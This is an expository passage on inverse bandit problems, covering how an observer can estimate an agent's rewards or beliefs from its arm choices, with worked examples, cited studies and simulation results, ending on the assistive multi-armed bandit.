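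### Estimating the gap from a UCB agent

A UCB agent never drops an arm completely, so the observer needs a different event. Guo and colleagues use the switching round, which is the last round in which the agent pulls the worse arm before going back to the best one.

Write $m_i$ and $m_*$ for the agent's averages for the worse arm and the best arm, and $w_i$ and $w_*$ for their confidence widths. A UCB agent pulls the arm with the highest average plus width, so when it pulls the worse arm,

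$$m_i + w_i \geq m_* + w_*, \qquad\text{which means}\qquad m_* - m_i \leq w_i - w_*.$$

When the agent returns to the best arm, the inequality reverses. If the averages and widths have hardly changed in between, the difference between the averages must be close to the difference between the widths. The observer can calculate both widths from the pull counts, and uses $w_i - w_*$ as the estimated gap.

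Suppose the agent switches arms about halfway through a 10,000-round game, after 150 pulls of the worse arm and 5,000 of the best one. The widths are 0.35 and 0.06, so the estimated gap is their difference, 0.29. If the averages stay the same, the agent will finish with about 166 pulls of the worse arm and 9,834 of the best. The widths will then be 0.33 and 0.04, which still differ by 0.29. The estimator uses the last switch because the averages are then based on the most rewards.

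The full proof is harder than this sketch suggests because the agent stops sampling an arm sooner after bad luck, which biases its averages, and because the switching round depends on the rewards. Guo and colleagues also had to show that a UCB agent has pulled both arms often enough by that round for the averages to be reliable.

### Can the observer just count pulls?

A simpler method would ignore the order of the choices and use only the total number of pulls. Good learners pull a worse arm a number of times roughly proportional to $\ln T/\Delta^2$, so an observer might estimate the gap as

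$$\hat\Delta_i = C_0\sqrt{\frac{\ln T}{n_i}},$$

with the same constant $C_0$ for every arm and every learning rule. Guo and colleagues reject this estimator because its error doesn't shrink towards zero as the game gets longer.

The right constant depends on how the agent learns. Suppose an agent pulls the worse of two arms 300 times in 10,000 rounds. The gap is about 0.50 if the agent uses successive elimination, but about 0.20 if it uses UCB with the same confidence widths. An observer who doesn't know which rule the agent uses can't tell which estimate is right, even with more rounds.

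Pull counts are much more useful when the observer does know the rule. Khamaru and Zhang (2024), in *Inference with the Upper Confidence Bound Algorithm*, proved that a UCB agent's pull counts become predictable in long games. With the width used here, the number of pulls of arm $i$ approaches

$$\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_*}} + \frac{\Delta_i}{\sqrt{2\ln T}}\right)^{-2},$$

where $n_*$ is close to the number of pulls of the best arm. They wanted to help statisticians who can see the rewards calculate valid confidence intervals, but the formula also works in reverse. Solving it for $\Delta_i$ gives the difference between the two widths at the end of the game, which is nearly the same as the estimate from the switching round. For a UCB agent with a known width, then, the final counts contain most of what the observer needs.

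The result also limits Guo and colleagues' objection to the simple estimator. With $C_0 = \sqrt{2}$, the estimator approaches the true gap for this UCB agent because it leaves out only the best arm's width, which shrinks towards zero. In the example with 166 pulls, it gives 0.33 instead of 0.29. *UCB algorithms for multi-armed bandits* (Han, Khamaru and Zhang, 2024) derives error bounds for the formula in games of finite length. For a gap of 0.29 and 10,000 rounds, this formula predicts the 166 pulls, whereas the classical long-run formula, $2\ln T/\Delta^2$, predicts about 219.

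### Better estimates cost the agent more regret

Guo and colleagues proved that both of their estimators come close to the lower limit. In a long enough game, the expected error is at most

$$c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln\left(\mathbb{E}[n_i]\sqrt{K}\right)}{\mathbb{E}[n_i]}},$$

where $K$ is the number of arms and $c$ is a constant that they don't specify. An observer who averaged the actual rewards would have an error proportional to $1/\sqrt{n_i}$. The logarithm adds a factor of only about 2.5 for 300 pulls and two arms, and it grows slowly.

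The game must be longer when the gaps between arms are smaller. With two arms and the usual width, the theorem requires the number of rounds $T$ to be at least $64\ln T/\Delta^2$, where $\Delta$ is the gap. That is about 2,000 rounds for a gap of 0.5 and 72,000 for a gap of 0.1. In shorter games, the observer may not even be able to identify the best arm.

In a two-armed bandit, the agent's expected regret $\mathbb{E}[R_T]$ is the gap $\Delta$ between the arms' mean rewards times the expected number of pulls of the worse arm. The observer's best achievable error is therefore roughly proportional to $\sqrt{\Delta/\mathbb{E}[R_T]}$, ignoring a logarithmic factor, so halving the error requires about four times as much regret.

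To study this trade-off, Guo and colleagues gave their agents a setting, $\alpha$, that widens the confidence margin:

$$w(n) = \sqrt{\frac{2(T^\alpha - 1)}{\alpha n}}.$$

As $\alpha$ approaches zero, this becomes the usual width. With a larger $\alpha$, the agent takes longer to drop an arm, and its regret grows in proportion to $T^\alpha$ instead of $\ln T$. The table gives approximate figures for an agent that uses successive elimination on two arms with a gap of 0.5 and rewards of 1 or 0.

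| Rounds | Setting | Pulls of the worse arm | Regret | Typical error in the gap, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Usual width | 295 | 147 | 0.041 |
| 10,000 | $\alpha = 0.25$ | 1,152 | 576 | 0.021 |
| 100 million | Usual width | 589 | 295 | 0.029 |
| 100 million | $\alpha = 0.25$ | 12,672 | 6,336 | 0.006 |

In the longer game, observing the more exploratory agent gives a far better estimate, but that agent loses more than twenty times as much as the less exploratory one. Someone designing an experiment may accept that loss to learn about every option, but an agent whose only goal is reward has no reason to.

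More regret doesn't always help the observer, though. An agent that pulled arms at random throughout the game would incur high regret without revealing anything about its utilities. The trade-off applies to agents whose rule for giving up on an arm depends on the rewards that arm has given.

### What the observer has to know

Both estimators require the best arm's mean reward and the agent's exact learning rule, including the constants in its confidence width. If that width is twice what the observer assumes, the true gaps are about twice the estimates.

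An observer who knows the type of rule but not its constants can still compare the gaps. Suppose a successive-elimination agent drops one arm after 300 pulls and another after 1,200. Whatever the constants, the confidence interval is twice as wide after 300 pulls as after 1,200, so the first arm is about twice as far below the best. That comparison may be enough for someone who only wants to know which options are close competitors.

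Guo and colleagues argue that assuming a known rule is reasonable when an engineer has used a standard algorithm to run an experiment, but this is a much stronger assumption for people. The paper's two algorithms have no built-in randomness, whereas people often vary their choices at random. Guo and colleagues leave such agents to future work. Petriconi and colleagues study randomising agents, but they estimate the agent's beliefs instead of the true rewards.

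### Simulations and battery charging

Guo and colleagues tested the estimators on simulated agents. In the main test, the two arms had mean rewards of 1 and 0.5 with Gaussian noise of variance 1, and the games lasted from 500 to 5,000 rounds. They ran the UCB agent 100 times and the successive-elimination agent 250 times, with $\alpha$ set to 0.15 or 0.25.

The estimates were more accurate for $\alpha = 0.25$, when the agent explored more. On a log-log plot of squared error against regret, the results for both settings fell on roughly the same line, with a slope close to −1. Doubling the regret therefore roughly halved the squared error, as the theory predicts. In a test with four arms worth 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, the errors were largest for the worst arms.

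The battery study used data on 224 fast-charging protocols. Each protocol was an arm, and its reward was the battery's expected lifetime. The researchers fitted a Gaussian to each protocol's lifetimes, using laboratory results and physical simulations, then had a UCB agent search for the best protocol. They chose 20 protocols that covered the range of lifetimes and rescaled the lifetimes so that the longest was 1.

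Over 250 runs, the estimates improved as the search went on. The researchers compared two temperature regimes, using four protocols in each. Mean lifetimes ranged from 573 to 1,208 in the high regime and from 901 to 962 in the low one. For a protocol with a similar lifetime in both regimes, the value was easier to estimate in the low regime, because the other protocols' lifetimes were closer to its own and the agent took longer to rule it out.

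In a third test, the arms were fruit-fly genes that might affect how well the influenza virus replicates. The error in one gene's estimated value differed little between sets of 100, 200 and 400 arms. This fits the upper bound, where $K$ appears only inside the logarithm.

In all these tests, the researchers ran the learning algorithm themselves, so they knew its rule and settings. The results support the theory, but they don't show how well the method would work on a log from somebody else's experiment.

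### Arms that share features

The estimators for separate arms fail when pulling one arm also teaches the agent about others. Suppose two numbers describe each film, one for action and one for romance, and a viewer's enjoyment is a weighted sum of them. A viewer with weights of 1 and 0.5 values a film with scores of 0.8 and 0.3 at 0.95. Every film she watches helps her estimate her weights, so she may rule out a film she has never seen. When she last watched a film therefore no longer shows how far its value is below the best film's.

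In a linear bandit, each arm is a list $a$ of $d$ numbers, and its mean reward is $\langle a, \theta\rangle$, the sum of those numbers weighted by an unknown list $\theta$. Guha, James and colleagues, in *One Shot Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Linear Bandits* (2024), showed how to estimate $\theta$ from the actions of one agent that uses the Phased Elimination rule.

The agent plays in phases, with a tolerance of $\varepsilon_\ell = 2^{-\ell}$ in phase $\ell$. It first chooses how often to pull each remaining arm to learn as much as possible about all of them. It then estimates $\theta$ from that phase's rewards and drops every arm whose estimated reward is more than $2\varepsilon_\ell$ below the highest estimate. Because the tolerance halves in the next phase, an arm that keeps the same share of the pulls must be pulled about four times as often.

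The observer sees the agent's pulls and which arms remain in each phase, and knows the agent's settings, the best arm and that arm's mean reward. Guha and colleagues' estimator uses arms that the agent dropped in the last phase. Such an arm survived the previous phase but not the last one, so the gap between its mean reward and the best arm's must lie in a narrow range.

For example, suppose the last phase is the sixth, so the tolerance is 1/64, and the agent's estimates are accurate to within half the tolerance. The dropped arm's gap is then at most 0.094. The estimator puts the gap at half of this, 0.047, so its error is at most 0.047. It estimates the gaps of $d$ dropped arms this way and then finds the $\theta$ that best fits their estimated rewards.

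Estimating $\theta$ precisely requires arms that point in sufficiently different directions. Suppose the best arm and the true $\theta$ are both (1, 0), and the agent has just dropped the arms (0.95, 0.3) and (0.95, −0.3). Each is worth 0.95, and the estimated value of each is 0.953, which gives an estimated $\theta$ of (1.003, 0). If the estimate were 0.02 too high for one arm and correct for the other, the second weight in $\theta$ would be off by 0.03. If the arms were (0.95, 0.05) and (0.95, −0.05), the same error would put the second weight off by 0.2.

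Arms that survive until a late phase have very small gaps, and in many bandits this means that they point in nearly the same direction as the best arm. Guha and colleagues therefore assume that the set of arms is dense and fairly smooth around the best one. They measure the smoothness by a number $\omega > 1$, and prove that, with high probability, the error shrinks with the length of the game in proportion to

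$$T^{-\frac{\omega - 1}{2\omega}}.$$

With $\omega = 2$, the rate is $T^{-1/4}$, so halving the error takes sixteen times as many rounds. As $\omega$ grows, the rate approaches $T^{-1/2}$, at which halving the error takes four times as many. They also prove that no observer can do better than about $\sqrt{d/T}$. This limit falls much faster with $T$ than the one for separate arms, because an agent that has settled on good arms keeps learning about the weights that all the arms share.

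In simulations, Guha and colleagues drew 4,000 arms from the surface of a round ball and from two other shapes. With six to eight dimensions, the error had slopes between about −0.41 and −0.49 on a log-log plot, close to the best possible rate. For a round ball, $\omega$ is 2, so the theorem guarantees a slope of only −0.25, which seems pessimistic.

They also simulated a recommender that learns a user's tastes from ratings. They sampled 6,000 users and 4,000 items from MovieLens, a collection of film ratings, and from Amazon music reviews, and reduced the ratings to a short list of weights for each user and item. The recommender learned the weights of ten randomly chosen users, and the observer saw only its recommendations.

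The table gives the error in $\theta$ relative to the size of $\theta$. Guessing zero for every weight would score 1.

| Arms | Dimensions | Observer's error | Agent's own error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round ball | 3 | 0.011 | 0.002 |
| Round ball | 8 | 0.281 | 1.136 |
| MovieLens | 2 | 0.286 | 0.004 |
| MovieLens | 8 | 0.503 | 0.463 |
| Amazon music | 2 | 0.125 | 0.002 |
| Amazon music | 8 | 0.396 | 0.595 |

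With eight dimensions, the observer sometimes estimated $\theta$ more accurately than the agent, even though only the agent saw the rewards. This is probably because the observer was given the best arm and its mean reward, and because the agent's final estimate uses only the last phase, when the remaining arms are fairly similar. The agent can identify the best of those arms even with a poor estimate of $\theta$. The observer's errors of 0.4 to 0.5 on the ratings data are still large, and ten users are too few for a precise comparison.

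Guha and colleagues acknowledge that their method works only for Phased Elimination, which is less common in practice than linear versions of UCB and Thompson sampling.

### Later work

Few researchers have followed up on these results. *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits* (2025) says that the inverse problem has received much less attention than the design of bandit algorithms. It cites only one earlier paper on the problem, by Hüyük and colleagues (2022), and omits the work of Guo and colleagues. According to Guha and colleagues, Hüyük's method learns from a single record of a Bayesian agent choosing among arms whose rewards depend on the situation. The method works well in experiments, but its estimates are not guaranteed to approach the truth.

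In *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025), several low-regret agents play a game repeatedly, and an observer tries to learn their utilities from their actions. This observer has more power because it can offer the agents payments that depend on what they do. Changing the payments serves much the same purpose as changing a known arm's payoff.

An observer who assumes only that the agent has low regret can narrow down its utilities. *Econometrics for Learning Agents* (2015) uses this assumption to infer a set of possible values, rather than a single estimate, for each advertiser in a repeated competition. In a bandit, an arm's share of the pulls times its gap can't exceed the agent's average regret per round. If that regret is at most 0.02, an arm with 10% of the pulls has a gap of at most 0.2. For an arm with 1% of the pulls, the limit is 2, which rules nothing out when rewards lie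 between 0 and 1.

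## What if the observer does not know how the agent learns?

An observer who knows exactly when an agent gives up on an arm can infer the arm's gap from the number of times the agent pulled it. Few observers know this about a person, and a log of someone else's experiment may not include the algorithm the agent used. Without the learning rule, the same pulls could come from an agent that likes an arm and learns well or from one that dislikes it and learns badly.

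### Any reward can fit any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide an agent into two parts. The reward function $R$ is what the agent wants. The planner $p$ turns those wants into a policy $\pi$, which specifies what the agent does in every situation. An observer who knows the policy looks for pairs that satisfy

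$$p(R) = \pi.$$

Every possible reward function belongs to such a pair, because it can be combined with a planner that ignores its input and always returns $\pi$. The theorem concerns agents whose next action depends only on the current state, but the state can include the agent's whole history. It therefore covers a bandit learner, whose policy maps past pulls and results to the next pull.

Suppose each arm gives out red and blue tokens, and an agent tries both arms for a while and then mostly pulls the one that has given more red. At least four kinds of agent would do this:

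- It likes red tokens and learns sensibly.
- It likes blue tokens and learns backwards, so it pulls whichever arm it has most reason to avoid.
- It has no interest in tokens and follows a fixed routine.
- It wants only to make the particular pull that it does make after each history, and it is greedy.

All four would make the same pulls in any further bandit, so the observer can't tell them apart by collecting more data. A strange enough belief could already justify any behaviour by Leike and Hutter's agent, even though that agent planned well. Here the observer can't assume that the agent plans well either.

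The ambiguity could lead an assistant acting on the agent's behalf to choose badly. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues that, whatever an assistant does, some reward function makes its regret at least half of the worst possible. With two arms and rewards between −1 and 1, an assistant that always pulls A has a regret of 2 per round if A is worth −1 and B is worth 1. Alternating between the arms limits its average regret to 1 per round, which is the lowest it can guarantee.

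### Why simplicity does not help

When many hypotheses fit the data, the usual remedy is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object.

1. Running a planner on its reward function produces the policy, and the instruction to do so is short. No pair that fits can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
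2. A few extra lines of code turn the policy into a strange pair, such as an agent that wants nothing and follows a routine. The strange pairs are therefore about as simple as any pair can be.
3. A sensible pair has to contain more information, because it describes which mistakes the agent makes and how large they are.

The third step is a conjecture supported by examples from human psychology. In one experiment, people changed how much they would pay for goods in response to irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account of their behaviour would have to include such details. People from different cultures also explain the same behaviour differently, which suggests that behaviour alone doesn't determine the explanation.

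The third step looks weaker for a bandit algorithm, because a UCB rule and a list of utilities make a short program, which may be the shortest description of the agent's policy. Even then, the sensible pair would only be as simple as the strange ones. Simplicity also can't rule out the agent that likes blue and learns backwards, because reversing both the reward function and the planner takes almost no extra code.

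(One could design a programming language in which the sensible pair happened to have the shortest code. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which operations like reversing a sign are short, and concede that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.)

### What a few assumptions restore

Armstrong and Mindermann still hope that minimal assumptions about the planner and the reward would let an observer infer the rest from enough data. They call these assumptions normative because the assumptions concern what counts as roughly rational behaviour and can't be learned from behaviour alone. People must already share some of them, since they constantly judge what others want and often agree.

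In the token example, two assumptions rule out the strange explanations. The first is that expecting more from an arm makes the agent more likely to pull it. This excludes the backwards learner and the fixed routine. The second is that the agent cares about the tokens and not about which pull produced them. This excludes the agent that wants only to do what it does. The observer can then conclude that the agent prefers red without knowing whether the agent uses UCB, Thompson sampling or something else.

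To find out how strongly the agent prefers red, the observer also needs to know how the chance of a pull depends on what the agent expects. Petriconi and colleagues assume such a relationship. They also assume that the agent at least approximately follows a learning rule from some family, rather than specifying one exact rule.

### Working back from choice probabilities

In each round, an agent in this family pulls arm $i$ with probability

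$$q_i = F\!\left(\frac{m_i - \kappa}{\sigma_i}\right).$$

Here $m_i$ is the agent's current estimate of the arm's mean reward, $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the agent's belief about that mean, and $F$ is a fixed curve that rises from 0 to 1. The threshold $\kappa$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. If $F$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $q_i$ is the probability the agent assigns to the arm's mean reward being above $\kappa$.

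The normal curve gives a rule that closely approximates Thompson sampling. Another curve in the family gives variational Bayesian optimistic sampling, which also approximates Thompson sampling and is proven to have low regret. Inferring preferences from Thompson sampling itself is harder, because its choice probabilities generally have no simple formula when there are several arms.

Suppose for now that the observer knows the choice probabilities exactly. It can calculate each $\sigma_i$ from the pull counts, as long as it knows the agent's prior variances and the noise in the rewards. It then applies the inverse of the curve to each probability, which gives

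$$z_i = F^{-1}(q_i) = \frac{m_i - \kappa}{\sigma_i}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad m_i = \kappa + z_i\sigma_i.$$

The threshold is unknown, but it is the same for every arm in a given round. Subtracting one arm's estimate from another's removes it:

$$m_* - m_i = z_*\sigma_* - z_i\sigma_i.$$

The asterisk marks the arm with the most pulls over the whole game, which the observer uses as a reference because it can't tell which arm is best. The result is the gap as the agent estimated it at that moment. The observer doesn't need to know what the agent expected at the start, because those expectations are already part of $m_i$. For the same reason, the observer can't tell whether a low estimate comes from a pessimistic prior or from bad results.

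### A worked example

An agent has two arms left in play. The standard deviation of its belief is 0.1 for its favourite and 0.3 for the other. It pulls the favourite with probability 0.80 and the other with probability 0.20. Under the normal curve, $z$ is 0.84 for the favourite and −0.84 for the other arm, so the gap is

$$0.84 \times 0.1 + 0.84 \times 0.3 \approx 0.34.$$

The table repeats the calculation for agents that are closer to settling, using the same two standard deviations. The last column shows what the observer would conclude if its estimate of the probability were off by 0.005 in either direction.

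| Chance of pulling the favourite | Gap in the agent's estimates | Observer's estimate with an error of 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.33 to 0.34 |
| 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.87 to 1.03 |
| 0.999 | 1.24 | 1.00 to infinity |

An agent that pulls its favourite arm 99% of the time behaves almost exactly like one that does so 99.9% of the time, but the gap in value between the two arms differs by 0.31 between these agents. At 80%, the same 0.9-point change in probability would move the gap by only 0.013. An observer who watches the 99% agent for 100 pulls has a 37% chance of never seeing it choose the other arm. The estimated probability would then be 1, and the estimated gap would be infinite.

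### Which rounds the observer can use

Petriconi and colleagues therefore estimate gaps only in what they call relevant rounds, where the agent pulls an arm other than the reference arm and both arms have a probability of at least $\gamma$, a threshold. With $\gamma = 0.2$, the first agent in the table has relevant rounds and the other two have none.

If the estimated probabilities are within $\eta$ of the true ones, the error in the gap is at most

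$$(\sigma_* + \sigma_i)\, c\, \eta,$$

where $c$ is the steepest slope of the inverse curve over the range in which the probabilities might lie. In the example, let $\eta$ be 0.01. If the observer uses only rounds in which both estimated probabilities are at least 0.2, the error is at most 0.015. If it accepts rounds with probabilities as low as 0.02, the limit rises to 0.15.

A high threshold gives more reliable estimates but leaves fewer rounds. With eight arms and $\gamma = 0.4$, a round counts only if two arms share at least 80% of the probability, which is rare while the agent explores widely.

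The paper's main measure of error averages over all rounds and counts every excluded round as zero, so it can fall simply because the observer uses fewer rounds. For example, if the observer's error is always 0.1 in the rounds it uses, the average error is 0.03 when those rounds make up 30% of the game and 0.003 when they make up 3%, even though the observer is no better at estimating gaps. Petriconi and colleagues give the same warning about their results for eight arms.

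### Estimating the probabilities

When an agent updates its beliefs only between batches of pulls, the observer can estimate its choice probabilities by counting how often it pulls each arm within a batch. Larger batches make these estimates more accurate but slow the agent's learning.

Petriconi and colleagues simulated this with four arms worth 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, Gaussian noise of variance 1 and games of 20,000 rounds. They tried batches of 500, 1,000 and 2,000 pulls. The method recovered the agent's internal gaps almost perfectly when given the exact probabilities. When it used counted frequencies instead, larger batches generally gave smaller errors and made the relevant rounds easier to identify.

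The estimates are quite uncertain even with large batches. By the paper's formula, with batches of 500 an observer can be 95% sure that every estimated probability is within 0.094 of the true value. With batches of 2,000, this error bound falls to 0.043. The guarantee on the gaps requires $\gamma$ to be more than twice the error bound, so with batches of 500 it covers only rounds in which both arms have a probability of at least about 0.19. Batches of 2,000 allow a lower threshold, but the agent then updates its beliefs only nine times before the last batch.

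People don't usually learn in batches. For agents that update after every pull, the researchers tried estimating the choice probabilities by counting choices over the last 20, 50 or 100 pulls. The probabilities change within such a window, so the count mixes old behaviour with new, and the method has no guarantee. In simulations, the errors in the estimates generally shrank as the agent settled, but by then fewer rounds were relevant.

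### If the rule or the prior is wrong

The method assumes that the agent's learning rule belongs to a particular family. To test it when that assumption is only roughly right, Petriconi and colleagues applied it to Thompson sampling and two other randomised rules, Maillard sampling and Boltzmann–Gumbel exploration. They gave the observer the exact choice probabilities, so that any error came from assuming the wrong rule. With two or four arms, the errors were largest for Maillard sampling. Using the wrong curve for an agent in the family also produced moderate errors.

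These tests included only games in which the agent's probabilities stayed within 0.2 of those the assumed rule would give. With eight arms and the normal curve, only three of the Maillard games qualified. The results therefore show that the method tolerates an assumed rule that is nearly right, but they provide little evidence about how it performs when the rule is far off.

With two arms, we can calculate the error for Thompson sampling. Under the normal curve, an agent in the family picks its favourite with probability $\Phi(\text{gap}/(\sigma_1 + \sigma_2))$. For a Thompson sampler, the divisor is $\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}$, which is smaller. If the agent in the worked example were a Thompson sampler and picked its favourite 80% of the time, it would believe the gap was 0.27, but the observer would infer 0.34. The overestimate is largest, about 41%, when the agent is equally unsure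 of both arms. The observer would still identify the favourite correctly.

A mistake about the agent's prior variance does the most harm early on. Suppose the true prior variance and the noise variance are both 1, and the observer takes the prior variance to be 4. After one pull, the observer overestimates the agent's uncertainty about that arm by 26%. After a hundred pulls, the overestimate is less than half a percent. In the simulations, these errors also generally faded as the agent collected rewards. They were largest when the observer was wrong about the best arm, because that arm enters every comparison.

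A mistake about the noise would still distort the observer's estimates after many pulls, because by then the agent's uncertainty is almost proportional to the noise's standard deviation. An observer who assumed twice the true standard deviation would end up estimating every gap at twice its true size.

The observer no longer needs the exact learning rule, but still needs the agent's prior variances (and covariances, if the arms are related), the reward noise, and usable estimates of the choice probabilities. An engineer might be able to look up the prior and noise values in an algorithm's settings, but the observer can't do that for a person. The method also requires an agent that divides its pulls among the arms. Lena and Omar never go next door, so neither has any relevant rounds.

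### Tracing beliefs over many years

*Inverse Contextual Bandits* (Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar, 2021) studies how an agent's beliefs change over a long record. In a contextual bandit, the options differ from round to round, and the agent sees each option's features before choosing. As in a linear bandit, the agent has to learn how much weight each feature carries. The observer sees the features and the choices but not the rewards, and tries to infer both the true weights and what the agent believed them to be at each point.

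One method assumes that the agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Those beliefs depend on rewards the observer does not see, so the program samples rewards that could explain the agent's choices, uses them to improve its estimates of the true weights and the agent's initial belief, and repeats. A second method assumes no particular learning rule, only that the agent's beliefs change gradually, so large jumps between rounds are unlikely.

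The second method was applied to records of patients registered for liver transplants in the United States between 1995 and 2020. Each donated organ is a round, and the patients on the waiting list are the options. The features include age, weight difference and several blood tests.

Two of those tests, creatinine and a measure of clotting called INR, mattered least in 2000 and became much more important over the following decade. MELD, a scoring system that gives both a heavy weight, came into use in 2002. Their importance then fell as more patients received exceptions to the score, and rose again after 2015, when an official cap limited those exceptions. Bilirubin, another component of the score, became more important only from 2008. The program had no information about these events.

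The match with the historical record is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the method recovered what doctors valued or believed. A new scoring rule can change who receives an organ even if nobody's beliefs about transplants change. Importance is also measured as each feature's share of the total weight, so one feature can lose importance just because another gains it. Hüyük and colleagues say that their method describes how an agent is effectively behaving, and they don't claim that it identifies the agent's real intentions.

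Real doctors' beliefs are not on record, so the researchers tested accuracy on simulated agents that chose among real patients. The table gives the average error in the believed weights for six of the seven agents. Always guessing equal weights gives errors between 0.24 and 0.48.

| Simulated agent | Observer assumes beliefs never change | Observer assumes Bayesian learning | Observer assumes gradual drift |
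|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the true weights from the start | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Learns by Thompson sampling | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Learns greedily | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Learns everything at one moment | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| Learns at a steady rate | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Learns, then partly forgets | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

The Bayesian method did best when the agent was a Bayesian learner or knew the true weights from the start, and the drift method did best for the last three agents in the table. The drift method also beat the assumption of fixed beliefs for every agent, so an observer who doesn't know the learning rule loses fairly little by assuming only gradual change. But each figure comes from five runs, and some of those for fixed beliefs are very uncertain. In the first row, for example, where the agent's beliefs are in fact fixed, the standard error of 0.24 is nearly as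 large as the error itself.

Some simpler ways of allowing for change made the estimates worse. Splitting the record into five or ten periods and analysing each separately usually gave larger errors than ignoring change, because each period had too little data. Another method, T-REX, assumed that later choices were better than earlier ones, and its estimates were about three times as far from the true weights as equal weights were. An agent can improve while its results get worse, for instance if later patients are sicker.

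*IBCB* (2024) extends this kind of inference to agents that learn in batches, and uses one optimisation problem for both randomised and deterministic rules. On an agent's log, it scored about 0.84 for fit, against 0.82 for Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, a small difference given the variation between runs.

### What a learner can reveal that an expert cannot

An observer who doesn't know the agent's learning rule has a reason to prefer watching experts, whose behaviour is at least stable. But Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, found that a learner can reveal more than an expert, even when the expert makes random errors. In their experiments, the observer sees each action's outcome but not how much the agent liked it.

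The first example has two buttons. One usually gives an apple and the other usually gives a banana, but with probability $\varepsilon$ the fruits are switched. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, each button is equally likely to give either fruit. An expert knows this and presses either one at random, so an observer can't learn from its choices which fruit it prefers.

A learner doesn't know that the buttons are identical, so it can mistake luck for a difference between them, and its next press then gives evidence of which fruit it prefers. Suppose that a fruit it likes moves its estimate for a button from 0 to 1, a fruit it dislikes moves the estimate to −1, and it follows the softmax rule with $\alpha = 2$. After getting an apple on its first press, it presses the same button again with probability 0.88 if it prefers apples and 0.12 if it prefers bananas. An observer who began with even odds on the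 two preferences is 88% sure, after seeing one repeated press, that the learner prefers apples.

When the buttons are reliable, the expert is more informative than the learner. At $\varepsilon = 0$, with the same utilities, the expert chooses the right button 98% of the time from the first press, while the learner's first press is a guess.

Giles and Chan found the same pattern in a larger simulation. An agent moved around a five-by-five grid with two reward squares, each worth between 0 and 4, which made 25 possible sets of preferences. When both agents' choices were very noisy, watching the learner could reveal more about these preferences than watching the expert, but the expert revealed more when the choices were more precise. In randomly generated problems, a single attempt by the learner revealed less than one by the expert, but the learner revealed more in total. An expert repeats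 the same near-optimal behaviour, whereas a learner reacts to a wider range of experiences.

### How much harm does a wrong model do?

The observer benefits from watching a learner only if it recognises that the agent is learning. In the grid simulation, the observer initially gave the true preferences a probability of 4%. When it mistook a learner for an expert, or an expert for a learner, the average probability was barely higher after 181 attempts. With so much data, such a low average may mean that the observer was often confident in the wrong answer.

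Getting the details of the learning rule wrong usually did much less harm than ignoring learning. Giles and Chan varied $\lambda$, which sets how much the agent learns from the rewards it later collects rather than from its current estimates of future rewards. When the agent's true setting was 0.5, an observer who assumed any value from 0 to 0.8 still gave the true preferences a probability of at least 20%. Only the most extreme mismatches were as harmful as ignoring learning.

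The worst errors came from the earliest attempts, when the learner was least like an expert. Giles and Chan think this supports letting people practise before recording their choices, as researchers commonly do. That reduces the error from assuming the person is an expert, but it also discards the changes in behaviour that help reveal a learner's preferences. Their tests used only simulated agents and small sets of possible preferences, and the observer always knew how noisy the agent was.

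An observer who is slightly wrong about that noise can make a large error about utilities. Suppose an agent chooses between two arms by the softmax rule with $\alpha = 1$, except that 1% of the time it picks an arm uniformly at random. The observer knows $\alpha$ but does not account for these random picks. If the arms' values differ by 1, the observer estimates a difference of 0.99. If they differ by 10, the agent picks the better arm about 99.5% of the time, and the observer estimates a difference of 5.3. The estimate would be the same if they differed by 100. Adding the random picks to the model would correct the false precision, but even then, no realistic number of pulls would show whether the difference was 10 or 100.

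## What happens when an assistant ignores that the person is still learning?

An assistant with the wrong model of a person estimates their preferences wrongly, just as an observer would. But the assistant also acts on that estimate, which affects what the person experiences next. For example, if a friend thinks Lena dislikes the restaurant next door and books a table at her usual restaurant every Friday, she never has the dinner that would prove him wrong.

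Chan and colleagues study this problem in what they call the assistive multi-armed bandit. Each round has three steps:

1. The person suggests an arm, based on the earlier pulls and their rewards.
2. A robot, which sees the suggestions but not the rewards, pulls either that arm or a different one.
3. The person sees which arm the robot pulled and receives the reward.

The robot and the person both aim to keep the person's regret low. The robot can always pull the arm the person suggests, so it can match what the person would achieve alone. It can't do better than the best bandit algorithm that sees the rewards, because it never has more information than that algorithm.

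### Helping someone who already knows

Suppose the person knows the best arm and suggests it with a fixed probability $f_*$, and suggests each worse arm $i$ with a smaller probability $f_i$. The robot pulls whichever arm the person has suggested most often so far. Chan and colleagues prove that the expected regret over the whole game is at most

$$\sum_{i} \frac{\Delta_i}{\left(\sqrt{f_*} - \sqrt{f_i}\right)^2},$$

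where the sum covers the worse arms. The chance that a worse arm is ahead in the count shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, so the total stays finite however long the game lasts. With two arms and a gap of 0.5, the limit is 1.25 if the person suggests the better arm 90% of the time, and about 25 if the person does so 60% of the time.

Helping an expert is therefore easier than solving the bandit problem, where every learning rule has at least logarithmic regret on some bandit.

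### How copying can lock in a mistake

The same robot can fail badly with a greedy learner. In the earlier example, the learner has a known arm worth 0.5 but first tries another that gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7.

This pull has a 30% chance of returning 0. If it does, the person's estimate falls below 0.5, so she suggests the known arm. Each arm now has one suggestion, and if the robot breaks ties in favour of the latest suggestion, it pulls the known arm. She learns nothing from that pull and suggests the known arm again, which puts it ahead in the robot's count. From then on, they always choose the known arm and lose 0.2 per round.

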